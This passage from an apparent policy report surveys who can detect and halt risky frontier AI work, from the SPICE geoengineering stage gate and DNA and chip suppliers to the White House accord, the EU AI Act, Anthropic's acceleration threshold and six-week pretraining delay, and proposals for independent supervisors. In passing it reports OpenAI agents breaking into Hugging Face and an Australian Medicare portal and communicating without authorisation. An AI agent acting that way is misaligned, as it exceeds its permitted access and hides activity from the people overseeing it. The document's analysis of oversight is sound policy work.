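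Some of the most valuable information is unlikely to come out through either employees or incidents. Suppose a developer decided to move most of its computing power from serving customers to automating its own research. This would not by itself break a reporting law, it might not cause an accident, and only a few senior people might know about it. An employee in California who wanted to report it would have to argue that the decision posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, probably before anyone knew what the research would produce.

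## Who can act on what is learned

A regulator that learned a developer was moving most of its computing power to automated research would still need a way to change that decision. Funders, suppliers, governments, courts and investors all have some leverage over developers, and a few AI companies have promised in advance to act on certain findings. So far, little of this has visibly changed what frontier AI companies do. The clearest exception came mostly from informal pressure by the US government.

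### The SPICE balloon

The best-known example of a funder's leverage in responsible innovation comes from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE) began in Britain in 2010 with about £1.6 million from public research councils. Its scientists studied whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned to hang a hose from a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and spray a little water from it. This test was meant to help engineers design a system twenty times as tall.

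The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council put a stage gate in front of this test, so the team could not go ahead until an independent panel had reviewed its plans. Phil Macnaghten, who had criticised earlier ethics programmes for having no influence on research, chaired the panel. It asked whether the team had:

- identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level
- complied with the relevant regulations
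- planned how to explain the project's nature and purpose clearly
- described possible uses and effects, and arranged to review them as it learned more
- found ways to understand what the public and interested groups thought

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three points. The council postponed the test that September, shortly before the planned launch, while campaigners called for its cancellation. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for geoengineering and a patent application that raised a possible conflict of interest. The rest of the project continued.

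The stage gate therefore delayed the test, but the researchers made the final decision. A review limited to safety would have allowed the balloon launch, because the water was harmless and the objections concerned what the experiment might lead to. Stopping the test also meant that engineers lost data they could have collected without hurting anyone.

Frontier AI has no equivalent funder. Private investors can also attach conditions to their money, but they have strong reasons to want speed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that is committed for years, and computers left idle during a pause earn nothing. As customers, governments have more room to set conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures use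 defence budgets to make suppliers explain who can stop a dangerous system.

### Suppliers of DNA, chips and computing power

Suppliers can refuse to sell what a project needs. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, check whether orders include DNA from dangerous organisms and who the customer is. The group says its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity for making genes to order.

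That leaves a fifth of the capacity outside the scheme, and members' screening is far from perfect. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A laboratory can also buy a machine and make short pieces of DNA itself. In 2024 the US government moved to require federally funded scientists to use suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the requirement.

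DNA suppliers are better placed to refuse customers than chip makers or cloud companies are. They can see what the customer wants to make, and each refusal usually costs them only one sale. A chip maker knows how many chips it has sold but not what the buyer will train with them. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses but can infer little from that about what the resulting model will be able to do. Turning away a frontier developer could also cost a chip maker or cloud company billions of dollars, and some cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, develop frontier models themselves.

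Chip suppliers are much more concentrated than DNA suppliers, which makes them easier to regulate. Just Security names Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Samsung among the few firms on which frontier models depend. It proposes that governments license training runs above a certain size and give developers access to the largest amounts of computing power only after a proper risk assessment. This condition would apply before training, when a developer can still change its plans easily. It would have less effect on a company that already had enough chips in its own data centres, unless the licence covered those too.

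The United States and its allies already restrict exports of advanced chips to China. This has limited what Chinese developers can buy, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The controls also don't determine how carefully American companies use their own chips.

### What companies have promised governments

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator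 should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training as well as release, which is an advantage over many laws. But none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort.

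*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. This makes the accord's effect hard to judge. OpenAI cited the accord in November when announcing its outside assessments, but Sam Altman had promised to admit assessors before the accord existed. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

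The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker still. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. A developer could therefore honour the Paris Call and still set its own limits on risk.

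Two other arrangements give governments a larger role, an American executive order of June 2026 and the European Union's AI Act.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Companies that volunteer | Every developer that puts a covered model on the EU market |
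| Main request | Internal controls, outside audit and a board committee | Outside testing where appropriate, and incident alerts | Government testing up to 30 days before release | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks |
| Who can formally stop a release | The company | The company | The company | The European Commission, within the EU |

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with a clear legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, and to test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can ask for access through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks the same fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules for these models.

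If the Office finds that a developer has not complied, it can request changes. If its testing raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting measures, the Office may talk with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

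This goes far beyond the state laws in California and New York. But Just Security points out that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. A developer that had made some effort could argue that it had done enough. But the vagueness also lets officials raise their expectations as methods improve, without waiting for a new law.

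These powers are only four months old, so they have had little time to change a developer's decision. They are also much stronger over products than over research. A developer that had to withdraw a model from sale in Europe would lose a large market, but it could still use the model in California to build the next one.

### How the US government influenced Claude Fable 5

The United States has no similar law, yet its government has had more visible influence over releases. *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, gives the most detailed account. Anthropic had to negotiate over several rounds before officials would accept the release of Claude Fable 5. The company explained and demonstrated its classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them, and eventually satisfied the administration.

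Leicht writes that the administration at one point imposed sweeping export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. He thinks it overreacted because it felt left out. He also writes that officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through Project Glasswing, its scheme for helping defenders use the Mythos model, and told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 series of models. The restriction on Mythos was not absolute or permanent, since Fortune (2026) reported on 2 June that Anthropic was giving access to another 150 organisations.

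This account of confidential negotiations comes from one commentator, Leicht, who is a critic of concentrated state power. If it is broadly right, the government changed the timing and conditions of several releases without much need for a specific law, because a company that depends on official goodwill has reasons to comply with a request. Leicht expects developers to ask for permission from now on.

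An executive order of 2 June made part of this process more regular. Under the order, companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The threshold for which models count is classified, and Leicht says the NSA is responsible for defining it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. In August the White House reviewed its testing framework with the companies but would not publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’* (2026).

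A month's notice lets officials test a model for hacking ability and warn the people who maintain important systems. But the company may already have used the model internally for much longer. Secrecy also means that if the government delayed a model, the public might not know whether officials had found a danger, fallen behind schedule or wanted something else from the company.

### Lawsuits

Courts can have some influence on a developer without seeing its model in advance. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the agents broke a California law on computer access, and that OpenAI cannot use their autonomy as a defense. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

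The prospect of such claims gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. But courts usually act after the harm, and damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $1 trillion would be financially ruined whether its model did $2 trillion or $20 trillion of damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting to keep existing liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz agrees because he considers liability vital but too weak to ensure safety alone.

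### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

In a trigger commitment, a company promises in advance to take a stated action when someone makes a stated finding. Much depends on who decides whether the finding has been made. Anthropic's safety policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

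- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- This is plausibly because AI is automating the research, and not because of more computing power or other inputs.

By early November, the company and outsiders had reached different views:

| Source | View |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | AI had sped up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
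| Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's review, 5 November | Models that Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |
| Cotra's post, 6 November | Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration already |

METR's conclusion is about an early warning threshold and Cotra's is about dramatic acceleration, so they are not the same finding. Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in its study of Anthropic or see the unredacted version. She applied Anthropic's published definition to METR's public report, as any outsider could have done.

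The disagreement is partly about a number nobody can measure precisely. The threshold of 2 was well within the range of uncertainty around METR's estimate, so Anthropic could reasonably say it had not established that it had crossed the threshold, while a cautious outsider could say it probably had. A better commitment would specify whether the developer must act when this is unclear. For example, it might require action once an independent assessor puts the chance that the threshold has been crossed at one in three.

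A doubling of overall progress is also a late warning. Cotra explains why by working backwards from the doubling to the speed-up of the researchers themselves:

1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If the two had contributed equally to past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
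2. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so it comes to between four and nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace for several months therefore takes even more help from AI, perhaps a tenfold speed-up.

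Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. If it is roughly right, Anthropic would reach its threshold only after AI had transformed its researchers' daily work. An earlier trigger could be based on the speed-up in particular research tasks, but a company would find that even harder to measure and easier to dispute.

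Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not put the policy into effect. The stock market filing came from a different kind of pressure, because companies can face penalties under American securities law for misleading investors about their risks. The public learned how close Anthropic thought it was to a safety threshold partly because the company was about to sell shares.

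### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that it would use the delay mainly to improve both, especially the protection of its model weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

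METR's findings came out in the same month, but the timing does not show that they caused the delay. Amodei said Anthropic had acted proactively, not in response to an incident or a credible concern about one. If Anthropic had tied the delay to its published threshold, outsiders could have checked whether it was keeping a promise. Instead, they know that the company paused and that it will judge when its security is good enough to continue.

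They also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause made so publicly. An employee might, but an outside assessor with access to records of computing use could settle the question more reliably.

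*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can still develop better methods and improve existing models.

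Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecast of 2 or 3 days could both be right, because six weeks might lose Anthropic a good part of its lead while giving everyone else a few extra days to prepare. But the forecast covers only the delay in capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent another country from stealing its next model, the benefit could be much larger than a delay of 2 or 3 days would suggest.

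In an experiment that may matter more, Anthropic also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The forecasters estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If that requirement began in January 2027 and applied to every improved model, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

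A waiting period would give assessors a chance to examine a new model before the developer used it to help build the next one. Fourteen days is short, and less than the EU's code of practice suggests for most outside tests. Sixty to 90 days would leave enough time to run the tests and discuss the results with the developer.

### Common limits on capability

If one company pauses, its competitors can continue. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan considers easy to game.

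Common limits have a clear advantage over a unilateral delay, because a company that stopped at the limit would not lose its position to a rival that obeyed the same rule. They could also apply during training, months before release. But OpenAI's proposal was not yet an agreement. Companies would still have to agree on the numbers, choose someone to check them and decide how to respond if a company passed a limit early.

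The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland argues that regulators can't avoid contested judgments when deciding whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities, because the science of risk assessment is still immature. Officials can measure computing power more easily than they can assess safeguards. A cap would also slow progress whether or not anyone had identified a danger. That is an advantage if the present pace is unsafe, but a serious drawback to people who think it is safe enough.

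### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the larger problem is that power over frontier AI is divided, so the people best placed to notice a danger often cannot stop it. Companies build the models and decide what to do with them. Evaluators can examine them and issue warnings. Investors can price risk, though they more often reward speed. Governments can regulate only within their own borders.

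They define control as an identifiable person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. That person must also be accountable for failing to act. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication in May 2026. The company had the authority to stop its agents throughout the next two months, but it did not understand the wider significance of the communication until an audit in July.

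Outside assessors have the opposite difficulty, since they may understand a problem but have no authority to act on it. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues list three things that bank supervisors have and Anthropic's plan leaves out: pay that the bank cannot cut off after a disagreement, known steps for escalating a concern, and the power to order the bank to act.

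Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay AI supervisors from a fund that all participating companies pay into. The supervisors could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A contract could give them this power before any law did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members and could expel them long before the United States had a central bank.

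Competition makes such a contract difficult, because the first company to sign would accept a restriction that its rivals had not. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies only to begin by publishing who can stop what, how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Publication would warn outsiders if checking kept falling behind development, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to close the gap.

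They also warn that a power is useless if nobody is willing to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and raised concerns about it for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI regulator would face similar pressure not to stop a company that the stock market and the armed forces depended on.

### For and against binding powers

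Voluntary restraint depends on who runs each company, as Just Security argued in the case of Mythos. It recommends giving regulators the power to test a model, much as they already test whether banks could survive a crisis, and to pause its release if it crosses a threshold set in advance by law.

Amodei would go further and let the government block internal training and use, as well as releases, if they present an unacceptable risk to the public. This fits the known incidents better, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal were internal, and a regulator whose powers began at release could not have stopped them.

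The strongest practical objection to early rules is that they are often wrong. Critics of California's vetoed 2024 bill argued that computing power was a poor measure of danger and that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would harm open-source development. Rules also age quickly. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles in an earlier report by a House task force. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of legislation and let an agency update them, but a less convincing reason to have no rules, because waiting will not make the technology easier to describe.

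Mistakes do less harm when a power is temporary. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, following a good signal led to an average loss of 2.9, of which false alarms accounted for 0.9. If the government could lift a mistaken restriction within weeks, and this cut the loss from each false alarm to a tenth, false alarms would account for 0.09 and the average loss would fall to about 2.1. A pause with a fixed end date, which officials could extend only by giving new evidence, would come closer to this quick reversal than an indefinite ban.

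Capture is harder to prevent. The companies know more than the regulator and can offer its staff better-paid jobs, so they may end up writing rules that suit them or doing the regulator's checks themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Leicht worries more about the government using the power for its own ends. He argues that once the NSA sees every important model first, officials can delay a release just by taking longer to test it. Classified information would make such decisions hard to challenge, and intelligence agencies could claim that only they knew enough to make them. He expects this power to grow one crisis at a time, often with the approval of people worried about AI safety.

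This danger is serious, but it is a better argument for a carefully limited law than for leaving things as they are. Leicht says American officials have already held up releases without clear legal authority. A law could require them to state their reasons, meet a deadline and defend the decision in court. Amodei likewise wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Leicht himself wants Congress to pass a law soon. He supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give outside evaluators a formal role. He would also divide oversight among civilian agencies, Congress and independent organisations to keep the intelligence agencies from controlling it.

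Dividing oversight in this way can avoid the problem that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. Several bodies could examine a model and publish warnings, while one named official could order a short pause and a court could quickly overturn that order. If all of them had to agree before anyone could act, a developer would have several chances to block or delay the decision.

Congress has not passed such a law, and Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety. On the day of the White House accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, the month Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model.
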